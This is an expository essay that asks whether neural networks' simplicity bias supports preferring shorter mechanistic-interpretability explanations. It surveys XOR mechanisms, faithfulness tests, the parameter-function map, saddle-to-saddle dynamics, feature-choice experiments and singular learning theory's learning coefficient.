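# Whether gradient descent's simplicity bias justifies preferring simpler explanations of trained networks

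## The argument and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so engineers can build a network that does its task without knowing how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks work. Researchers record the numbers the network computes between input and output, and propose an algorithm that these computations carry out.

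Researchers sometimes propose two conflicting explanations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) both explained how a network performs the same algebraic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they describe inconsistent mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the case to show that interpretability lacks systematic criteria for choosing between explanations. If both explanations pass every test anyone thinks to run, which one should a researcher believe?

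It is natural to prefer the simpler of two explanations, and there seems to be a special reason to do so for neural networks. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and if a network is probably simple, a simple description of it is probably right. This argument applies "simple" to three different things (what the network computes, how it computes it, and what a person writes down about it), so it works only if simplicity carries over from each to the next.

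### One function, two mechanisms

XOR is the smallest example in which these come apart. It takes two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and gives 1 for "one input or the other, but not both". Here are two ways to compute it:

- The *subtracting* mechanism works out "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the "or" is on and the "and" is off.
- The *two-case* mechanism works out "A and not B" and "B and not A", and outputs 1 when either is on.

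| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either mechanism fits in a network with two neurons between the inputs and the output. Let each neuron multiply its inputs by its weights, add them up, and switch on if the total reaches a threshold. For the subtracting mechanism, both middle neurons give A and B a weight of 1, with thresholds of 1 and 2, and the output neuron weighs them +1 and −1. For the two-case mechanism, one middle neuron has weights +1 and −1, the other −1 and +1, and the output neuron adds them. (All the remaining thresholds are 1.)

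The *function* of a network is the output it gives for every possible input. These two networks have the same function. The *mechanism* is how a network computes its function, meaning the intermediate quantities and steps its weights carry out. The mechanisms of these two networks differ by more than labelling. In the subtracting network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same intermediate values, with "or" on and "and" off. The two-case network produces different intermediate values for those inputs, but the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

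An *explanation* is a human-readable description that claims to state a network's mechanism and can be wrong about it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "what", the proposed algorithm, and a "where". The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that runs from input to output. It goes with a mapping that specifies which activations of which neurons count as, for example, "A and B is on".

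### Passing the tests

An explanation is *faithful* if it passes two kinds of test. One kind, tests of agreement, concerns behaviour. In the version that Méloux and colleagues use, the experimenter runs the circuit outside the network and measures the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's, so a perfect score is zero.

In an intervention test, the experimenter changes an intermediate quantity in the proposed algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's neurons, and checks that both give the same output. For example, when A and B are both 1, the algorithm in the subtracting explanation outputs 0. Setting "A and B" to 0 changes that output to 1. If the explanation is faithful, setting the matching neuron to its "off" value has to change the network's output in the same way.

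For the two-neuron networks above, the tests are enough to show which explanation is correct. The two-case explanation does not fit the subtracting network, because the network's middle neurons are in the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so "A and not B" cannot be recovered from them. The tests are rarely this conclusive for trained networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, tested two candidate algorithms, and found that both aligned perfectly with the network, each in more than one place. Spare neurons are probably part of the reason, since the number of competing explanations increased with network size.

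This is *non-identifiability*, in which several incompatible explanations pass the same tests of faithfulness. Two different explanations can both be true if they describe the network at different levels of detail or explain different behaviours. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare explanations of the same behaviour that simplify the network in the same way, and count two as incompatible only if they describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

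So a faithful explanation can be false, though not everyone uses the word this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where each stage of the explanation matches what the network does internally. Explanatory faithfulness is close to truth. They also argue that success in tests is good evidence for it, because it would be a kind of miracle if an explanation predicted the activations at every layer and held up under intervention but was badly wrong. That seems reasonable for an explanation without rivals. But if two incompatible explanations both succeed, at least one has succeeded despite being wrong, unless the network really runs both algorithms side by side.

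### Training and simplicity

*Gradient descent* is the standard training procedure. It starts with random weights and uses a score, the loss, that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. At each of many steps, it calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves every weight a little in that direction. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates these directions from a small random batch of examples.

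Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so many functions fit those examples perfectly and differ only on other inputs. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the data therefore don't determine which of these functions the network learns, so the learning algorithm must. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions among those that fit. It is a by-product of the architecture and the training procedure, and can occur even if the loss has no term that rewards simplicity.

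The usual theoretical measure of a function's simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces a given object. For example, a function of twenty yes-or-no inputs can be written as a table with 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million. The function "output whatever the first input is" takes one line of code. A table filled in by coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about a million bits.

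Kolmogorov complexity is hard to apply for two reasons. No algorithm can calculate it for every object, so experimenters use stand-ins, such as how far a compression program shrinks the table. Its value also depends on the language used for the description. Changing the language can add at most a fixed number of bits, no more than the length of a program that translates between the two. That is usually negligible compared with a million bits, but it matters a great deal for XOR, whose whole table is four bits long and which a language may well represent with a single symbol. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which individual models are simple holds across all encodings. This is perhaps too strong for enormous differences in complexity, but the encoding can determine which of two short explanations counts as simpler.

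### The four steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training favours simple functions.
2. A network that computes a simple function does so by a simple mechanism.
3. A simple mechanism has a short human-readable explanation.
4. So, among equally faithful explanations of a network, the shorter is likelier to be true.

The conclusion is about *priors*, the probabilities that hypotheses have before the evidence in question comes in. For two explanations E₁ and E₂ and test results D, Bayes' theorem gives

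P(E₁ | D) / P(E₂ | D) = [P(D | E₁) / P(D | E₂)] × [P(E₁) / P(E₂)].

If both explanations predict the test results equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after testing are the same as the odds before. Any reason to prefer the shorter explanation must come from the prior, and the simplicity bias is supposed to supply that reason. But two explanations of XOR describe the same function, so a preference for simple functions raises or lowers the probability of both equally. The bias can favor one over the other only if simplicity carries over from the function to the mechanism and from the mechanism to the explanation, so the argument needs steps 2 and 3.

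A brief literature search found nobody who states all four steps as a single argument, though somebody may have. The argument combines claims that different people make separately, with very different degrees of confidence.

Step 1 is an empirical claim with some mathematical backing, and it has the most support. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that networks with a stronger simplicity bias did significantly better on simple targets, and that this advantage shrank as the targets became more complex. It also treats simplicity as one of many biases that networks probably have. Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, derives an exponential bias towards simple output functions from the repeated application of logical rules in a fully connected architecture, which would mean that at least part of the bias exists before gradient descent begins. Whether the property that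 training favours should be called "simplicity" remains an open conceptual question. Sterkenburg and colleagues question this forcefully, but they mainly criticise the further claim that simple models therefore predict well on new data, which the four-step argument does not need.

Step 2 is also an empirical claim, though it is easy to mistake for a matter of definition. A function with low Kolmogorov complexity can be computed by a short program, but a particular network that computes it may run a longer one. For example, a network could compute XOR using many unnecessary intermediate quantities that cancel out.

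The people who come closest to asserting step 2 hold instead that training acts on mechanisms directly. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, suggests that gradient descent is biased towards general circuits and that this explains grokking, the sudden late jump in which a network that had only memorised its examples begins to get new ones right. In a forum answer, *Favorite most obscure research on understanding DNNs*, he adds that he is not certain the hypothesis is correct. A related but broader idea is that deep learning amounts to a search for simple programs. By contrast, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* proposes that once training has found a strategy that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than replacing it, even with a simpler one.

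Step 3 has a conceptual part, which is the choice of a *description language*, the primitive terms in which people write an explanation and count its length. It also has an empirical part, which is whether the quantities a network uses correspond to anything people can grasp. The nearest published claim is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems is human-understandable; in its weak form, most of it is. They present the principle as a conjecture on which the whole field depends, and say they offer no arguments for its truth. Even if it is true, it implies only that people can understand the explanations, and step 3 also needs the explanations to be short. Their own example of a zip file suggests that an explanation can have one of these properties without the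 other, since the file is shorter than the original data but reading it doesn't help anyone understand the data.

Whether the conclusion, step 4, follows from steps 1 to 3 is a question of logic and probability, and the inference has a gap. Those steps give a reason to think that the true mechanism has *some* short explanation, but they do not rule out a false explanation that is even shorter.

Some people defend step 4 by itself, for reasons unrelated to gradient descent. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list simplicity among the virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, all else equal. They draw their reasons from the philosophy of science, where the standard example is the sun-centred model of the solar system against the earth-centred one with its epicycles. They distinguish three measures of simplicity (the number of entities an explanation posits, its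 description length, and its Kolmogorov complexity), note that different measures may rank explanations differently, and regard the choice of measure for interpretability as an open problem.

Méloux and colleagues doubt the whole approach, and ask whether to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival. The XOR pair is such a case, since the subtracting mechanism takes four operations and the two-case mechanism takes five when both are written with "and", "or" and "not". If "and not" counts as a single operation, each takes three.

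## How training comes to favour simple functions

The loss need not reward simplicity, so the bias towards simple functions must come from something else. The most developed explanation is that it comes from how weights map to functions.

Each setting of the weights produces exactly one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, call this correspondence the *parameter-function map*. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Take a network whose last neuron outputs 1 if its total input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is high enough, the network outputs 0 for every input with almost any values of the other weights, so "always 0" takes up a large region of the space of possible weights. An irregular function,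 whose outputs follow no simple pattern, takes up a tiny region because many weights must have fairly exact values at once. Setting the weights at random would therefore produce "always 0" often and any particular irregular function almost never.

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. On this explanation, step 1 holds only if both P(f) is much higher for simple functions than for complex ones and training finds each function with probability roughly proportional to P(f).

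### A ceiling on complex functions

In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived an upper limit on such probabilities for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply it to the map from weights to functions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

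The limit holds because a common output is easy to describe. Anyone who knows the map can work out each function's probability and use a code that gives common functions short codewords, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. A good code uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f, so a function that turns up once in a thousand draws needs about ten. The codeword and a description of the map together describe f completely, so the complexity of f can't be much more than their combined length. A very complex function must therefore have a low probability.

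This only works if the description of the map is short compared with the complexity of f. That is plausible for a large table and a standard architecture, because a few lines of code can specify the architecture. It fails for XOR, whose whole table is shorter than a description of any network. The map must also send many weight settings to the same function, since otherwise the probabilities could not differ. Finally, the random weights must come from a distribution that is simple to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that ordinary networks meet these conditions.

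Even then, the formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability. A map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it, and Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the argument does not prove that a map has a bias, only what form a bias would take. A simple function's probability can also be far below its limit. Statistical arguments suggest that randomly drawn outputs usually have probabilities close to the limit, but random draws seldom include the simple functions that a network rarely produces, so we can learn little about those functions from these arguments. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks have the bias.

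### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough that they could count individual functions. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one yes-or-no output. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns a yes or no to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them.

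The experimenters drew between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights, depending on the run, and counted how often each function appeared. They measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv compression method, which treats the 128 outputs as a string and breaks it into patterns. A repetitive string needs few patterns and counts as simple. Every function that appeared often had low complexity. The repeats themselves are evidence that random weights favour some functions, because ten billion draws from 3 × 10³⁸ equally likely functions would almost certainly all be different.

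The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the probability P(f) of a function f is inversely proportional to its rank. If the law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because a sample of 10¹⁰ can directly show a range of at most ten orders of magnitude.

Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity, a function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for it, and with two measures of how easily its output changes when an input does. To test a more realistic case, the experimenters gave random weights to a four-layer image network and looked at how it classified 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The labellings it was likely to produce were again simple, this time measured by how densely the boundaries between classes run among the images.

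### From random weights to trained ones

Suppose you drew a network's weights at random and kept only the settings that fit every training example. The remaining functions would have the same relative probabilities as before, by Bayes' theorem with P(f) as the prior. Nobody trains large networks this way, but the procedure is a useful benchmark. The open question is whether SGD, which works very differently, finds each function as often as random sampling would.

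Valle Pérez and colleagues first trained the seven-input network repeatedly with two variants of SGD and compared how often it reached each function with the probabilities from an approximate Bayesian calculation. They left out plain SGD because it never fitted the training examples perfectly on this task. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, and the team called the result promising but in need of much more work. A 2021 paper by an overlapping team, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, extended the comparison to many datasets and architectures. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, summarise its finding as agreement "to first order", with smaller deviations that depend, for example, on how one tunes the training procedure.

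This is good evidence for step 1 when the choice is between a very simple function and a very complex one, but much weaker evidence when the two functions differ by only a few bits. When probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, first-order agreement still allows an individual function's probability to be off by a factor of ten, which corresponds to just over three bits of complexity.

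### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues point out that nobody could change the simplicity bias much in the early experiments, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for how they behaved after training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, their own study, published in final form in 2025, avoided this problem by using a different type of neuron, tanh, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are large, it enters a *chaotic regime*, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the simplicity bias weakens. In ReLU networks, the size of the weights makes hardly any difference to the bias.

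The researchers varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 in a tanh network with ten layers of 40 neurons, again with seven yes-or-no inputs. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 rows of a target table until it got all 64 right, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. With a standard deviation of 1, the function that training reached most often was typically simpler than the target. At 8, in the chaotic regime, training typically ended at functions more complex than the target. In another test, with 100 training rows and 10,000 runs, every solution had a complexity of about 70 or less when the standard deviation was 1, and about 70 or more when it was 8.

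A bias towards simple functions still exists in the chaotic regime. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* estimates that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias is far too weak to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the network with the smaller weights, the probability of each function, P(f), falls at about the same rate, as 2^(−K). The two trends cancel, so before training this network is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complex one.

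A rough calculation shows why the rate matters so much once there are training data.

- A function unrelated to the target fits m training rows by luck with probability 2^(−m), so about 2^(K−m) functions of complexity K fit by luck.
- If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), these lucky fits together have a weight of 2^(−m) at every level of complexity. A target of complexity T has a weight of 2^(−T), so it outweighs all of them combined once m is comfortably larger than T.
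- If P(f) falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the lucky fits at complexity K have a weight of 2^(K/2−m). With 64 training rows and complexities of up to 128 bits, the most complex ones have a weight of about 1, against 2^(−T/2) for the target. The complex functions win.

SGD did not make up for the weaker initial bias. The same seems to be true on real images. When Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. This is the best evidence so far that the bias at the start of training largely determines how simple the trained function is. The researchers could not make the bias much stronger than normal, so the experiment tests only the effect of weakening it.

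### Whether gradient descent is the source

Those results count against gradient descent as the main source of the bias, since both tanh networks were trained the same way and only one ended up with simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied networks without any training. They assigned random weights to networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. They then measured the picture's complexity in several ways, including its average frequency (how rapidly the output varies across the grid) and how well it compressed.

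Nearly all ReLU networks produced simple pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine neurons produced much more complex pictures as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal quantities together increased complexity, and the number of neurons per layer made no difference. Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no simplicity bias in general but that popular components do, perhaps because researchers kept the components that worked.

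They also built a network with no bias toward low frequencies. With random weights, its pictures look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless. If gradient descent had a strong simplicity bias of its own, training should have made this network useful.

Two further pieces of evidence support the same view. Chiang and colleagues trained networks with methods that use the value of the loss but not its slope. Teney and colleagues report that these networks did well on new data as often as networks trained by gradient descent. This evidence is indirect, because a network can do well on new data for reasons other than simplicity. The second piece of evidence is theoretical. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reviews work on networks of unlimited width, in which training reduces to a simpler method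 whose biases are fixed in advance by the architecture. For common architectures, these biases strongly favour simple functions.

### Learning one unit at a time

Gradient descent may still add to the bias towards simple functions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) makes the strongest case for this. It starts from a familiar pattern in which the loss stays level for a long time, drops suddenly, and levels off again. The level stretches occur near *saddles*, which are settings of the weights where the loss has zero slope but curves downwards in some direction.

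Zhang and colleagues prove that solutions of narrow networks reappear in wider ones. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its lowest possible loss. If we add a second neuron with all its weights at zero, then in many architectures the wider network computes the same function and its loss again has zero slope. But this point is generally a saddle, from which the wider network can reach a lower loss. They also prove that a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one during training. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron.

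If all the weights start out small, training passes close to these special settings in one of two ways, depending on the architecture.

In a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, the weights grow exponentially along different directions, at rates that depend on how strongly the inputs and outputs correlate in the training data. If the weights start at about 0.001 and the second-strongest direction grows half as fast as the strongest, the second has only reached about 0.03 when the strongest reaches 1. At that point, all the neurons line up with the strongest direction, and the network computes a function of rank one, meaning that only one direction in the input affects the output. If all the correlations are equally strong, the directions grow together and the network skips these lower-rank stages.

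The other route occurs in networks where a neuron's effect depends on the square of its weights, including a simplified form of attention, the component that lets language models combine information from different words. In these networks, a larger weight grows faster even relative to its size, so one unit gets ahead while the others stay near zero. In the simplest version, a weight v grows at the rate v², which gives v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

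Either way, training approaches a solution that needs one unit, stays near it for a while, and then moves on to one that needs two. In this theory, a function is simple if the architecture could express it with few units, which may be neurons, attention heads, or convolutional kernels (small image filters). The network may use many more units than the function needs, as in the linear case, where every neuron helps compute a rank-one function.

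The theory's analysis of training dynamics covers only two-layer networks, although deeper ones often showed the same pattern in simulations. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) extends part of the theory to deep ReLU networks that start with small weights. It proves that the best direction of escape from the first saddle is biased towards low rank in the deeper layers, but the claim is limited to that first escape. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks with large random initial weights generally don't show the pattern, and tanh networks probably don't either.

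The two accounts are compatible, and both make the initial weights important. They differ for ReLU networks with large initial weights, where the parameter-function map still favours simple functions but the saddle-to-saddle mechanism stops working. On present evidence, the phrase "gradient descent's simplicity bias" overstates gradient descent's role. That alone doesn't weaken the four-step argument, which only needs trained networks to compute simple functions, whatever the cause. It does mean that step 1 holds only for some networks, so anyone relying on it should check the type of neuron, the normalisation and the size of the initial weights.

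### Predicting which feature a network uses

The bias is most useful to a researcher with a trained network when it predicts something specific. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images that were half handwritten digit from MNIST and half photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. A network could tell the classes apart by the digit, the vehicle or both.

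They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then scrambled one half of each image at a time so that it was no longer related to the class. Scrambling the vehicles had no effect on the networks' outputs, but scrambling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. All four networks had relied on the digits alone, as the simplicity bias would predict.

In this experiment, calling the digits "simpler" rests partly on intuition. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes, but they only assume by analogy that digits need fewer than vehicles. The vehicles were also slightly less informative, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Their artificial datasets avoid both problems, because one feature needs a single straight boundary, the others need several pieces, and every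 feature predicts the class perfectly. The networks used only the simplest feature, even when the dataset also contained 249 complex ones.

In a harsher version, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. Fully connected networks still ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on new data, though they could learn those features when the simple one was absent. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they must have fitted most of the remaining, ambiguous examples in a way that did not generalise. Whether a rule plus memorised exceptions is simpler than a more complicated rule without exceptions depends on how one measures simplicity.

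These experiments concern which function a network learns. A function that uses the digit and one that uses the vehicle give the same outputs on the training images but different outputs for a zero above a truck. Step 1 can help answer this kind of question without steps 2 and 3.

### When more data changes the answer

The preference for a simple feature can weaken as the training set grows. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models this as a trade-off between two quantities measured in bits. L is the number of bits needed to describe a predictor, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per training example when the predictor is imperfect. With N examples the total is L + N × D, and the network should learn the predictor with the lowest total.

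Suppose predictor 2 is more complex than predictor 1 but also more accurate. It gives the shorter total description when the number of examples, N, exceeds (L₂ − L₁)/(D₁ − D₂), where L is the number of bits needed to describe a predictor and D is the number of bits per example needed to encode the data using it. If predictor 2 takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, its total is shorter above 10,000 examples.

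To test the model, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. Each image also had a watermark from a set of patterns and a colour that partly predicted the answer. Colour is easy to learn, the shape of the digit is harder, and the watermarks are harder still because a network has to memorise them. As the training set grew, networks moved from using colour to using shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks shifted gradually, whereas the model has them switch all at once. The model also covers only predictors that use entirely separate features.

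The measure of simplicity is also less independent of the result than one would like. Marty and colleagues estimate L by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up how much worse they predict than the final network, so a simple predictor is by definition one that networks learn from few examples. It isn't very surprising, then, that networks trained on few examples prefer it, and the success lies in predicting where the switch comes.

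The formula can also explain Shah and colleagues' results. When the simple and complex features are both perfect, D is zero for each, so no amount of data will favour the complex one. When the simple feature is right only 95% of the time, a large enough training set should produce a switch to the complex one, and theirs was presumably too small.

A network trained on a lot of data may not use the simplest feature that works reasonably well. A researcher who uses simplicity to predict what a network has learned therefore needs to know roughly how much data it was trained on.

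### What "simple" means for a function

In the results so far, "simple" has several senses, all of which describe functions. Mechanisms need a measure of their own, such as the learning coefficient, and so do explanations, such as description length.

| Property | A function is simple if... | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Short compressed table | a compression program shrinks its list of outputs a lot | Valle Pérez and colleagues, Mingard and colleagues, Teney and colleagues |
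| Low frequency | its output varies slowly as the inputs change | Teney and colleagues |
| Low rank | few independent directions in the input affect the output | Zhang and colleagues |
| Few units | the architecture can express it with few neurons, kernels or heads | Zhang and colleagues |
| Few straight pieces | the boundary between its classes has few of them | Shah and colleagues |
| Few features | it depends on few properties of the input | Shah and colleagues, to describe what networks learned |
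| Few examples | a network learns it from a small training set | Marty and colleagues |

Functions on which these measures of simplicity disagree are easy to find. Copying 100 numbers from input to output takes one line of code but has rank 100, the highest possible. A majority vote among 49 yes-or-no inputs has a single straight boundary but depends on all 49 inputs, while XOR depends on only two inputs but needs two straight lines to separate its classes. A neuron with a thousand irregular weights is only one unit, but writing down what it computes takes a long list of numbers.

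Measures of simplicity differ only slightly on the functions that random networks typically produce. Teney and colleagues found close correlations between frequency, compressibility and a measure based on polynomials. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found correlations between their complexity measures, though some detected regularities that others did not. So we can often speak of "simple functions" without saying which sense we mean.

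Modular arithmetic is an exception because it is simple when measured by program length but complex when measured by frequency. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division takes one line of code, but the output jumps whenever the sum reaches a multiple of the divisor. Teney and colleagues give it as an example of a complex function for which a designer might want to weaken the simplicity bias. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues reached conflicting explanations of networks trained on a similar algebraic task. A bias towards short programs would favour functions like these, whereas a bias towards low frequencies would work against them, and networks would be learning them in spite of it. Experiments on random networks can't easily settle which bias is at work, because the two measures agree on most of the functions those networks produce.

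## Whether training also favours simple mechanisms

The best argument for step 2, the inference from simple functions to simple mechanisms, is that training favours simple mechanisms directly and the functions are simple as a result.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability and at AI companies hold some version of the *program-synthesis hypothesis*, the view that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is any computation composed of small pieces that each handle only a few inputs, like a circuit of logic gates. The idealised form of this search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, but under the hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar programs by a different and much faster method.

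On this view a network has three levels: the weights, the *effective program* (another name for the mechanism) that the weights carry out, and the function that the program computes. The weights are like the configuration file that engineers load to wire up a field-programmable gate array, a type of chip. Every file for a given chip has the same length, but one may connect three gates and another three thousand. Similarly, all networks with a given architecture have the same number of weights, but some may use only a small part of them.

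The middle level matters because gradient descent works on an implementation. Each training step depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a shorter program for the same function far away in weight space does not affect it.

Two settings of the weights can compute the same function and still train differently. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. It computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01. If training pushes the output up, a changes at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, so their product grows at a rate proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 in the first network and about 10,000 in the second, so after one step the two no longer compute the same function.

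So training can distinguish between implementations, but that alone doesn't give it a preference for simple ones. The direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from looking inside networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, researchers traced a detector for dog heads back to detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and found that many larger detectors reuse the same small parts. This is good evidence that networks can learn programs in the sense above. It is much weaker evidence that they learn the shortest ones, and results this clean are rare. (A learned program might also be simple but illegible to us, which would explain why.)

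The hypothesis that training favours simple programs is also hard to test until somebody specifies which weights carry out which program. Programs are discrete, but weights vary continuously, so we can move gradually from a network with an extra subroutine to one without it, with no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. The most promising attempts to make the hypothesis precise start from degeneracy.

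### Why degenerate solutions are more probable

*Degeneracy* is freedom to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A mechanism that needs only three of ten neurons leaves the incoming weights of the other seven free, so a large region of weight space implements it. A mechanism that needs all ten constrains more weights, so its region is smaller.

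The counting argument for simple functions extends to mechanisms. The probability that random weights compute a function f, P(f), is the sum of the probabilities of all the mechanisms that compute it. If one mechanism's region of weight space has a million times the probability of another's, random weights that compute f are a million times as likely to use the first mechanism.

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Watanabe developed, gives a precise measure of how large these regions are. Start from a solution, meaning weights at which the loss is as low as it gets nearby, and ask what volume of the surrounding weights has a loss at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and a lower value means a more degenerate solution. Two weights, x and y, are enough to show how it works:

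- If the extra loss is x² + y², the weights within ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1.
- If the extra loss is x², then y is free. The weights within ε form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10. A network with d weights and no degeneracy has λ = d/2.

The learning coefficient also determines how probable a solution is in the *posterior*, the distribution that a Bayesian learner reaches by updating its prior over the weights on n examples. Weights whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum become improbable, so most of a solution's probability comes from the volume within 1/n of it, which is roughly n^(−λ). If L is the solution's average loss per example, the negative logarithm of its probability is approximately

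F = nL + λ log n.

F is called the free energy, and the solution with the lowest F is the most probable. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, their learning coefficients are 10 and 12, and there are 10,000 examples. The nL terms cancel, so the free energies differ by 2 × log(10,000), or about 18.4. The odds are therefore e^18.4 to 1, or about 10⁸ to 1, in favour of the more degenerate solution, which has the lower coefficient.

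Two mechanisms for the same function always have the same loss, so only their degeneracy distinguishes them in the formula. Step 2 needs this kind of preference, which a bias towards simple functions cannot supply. If the functions differ, a slightly better fit can outweigh greater degeneracy. In the example, the formula favours the less degenerate solution if its loss is lower by more than 0.0018 per training example. Much as in Marty and colleagues' model, more data favour the better fit, because n grows faster than log n.

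### From degenerate to simple

The formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but SGD does not sample from one. It starts at a single point and follows local slopes, so it may never come near the most probable region. The earlier comparisons between SGD and Bayesian sampling don't show whether both favour the same mechanisms, because they counted two mechanisms for the same function as one result. We can expect the two methods to differ in some cases. For example, a pseudorandom function has a short program but outputs that look random. Weights can encode such a program, so a Bayesian learner would give it some probability, but gradient descent would almost certainly never find it, because partly correct weights fit the data no better than wrong ones.

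The other gap is that a low learning coefficient (λ) does not by definition imply a short algorithm. A single linear layer that takes 100 numbers and outputs 100 numbers has 10,000 weights and no degeneracy, so λ is 5,000 whatever the layer computes. Copying the input takes one line of code, and multiplying it by a table of 10,000 random numbers takes a very long program, but λ is the same for both.

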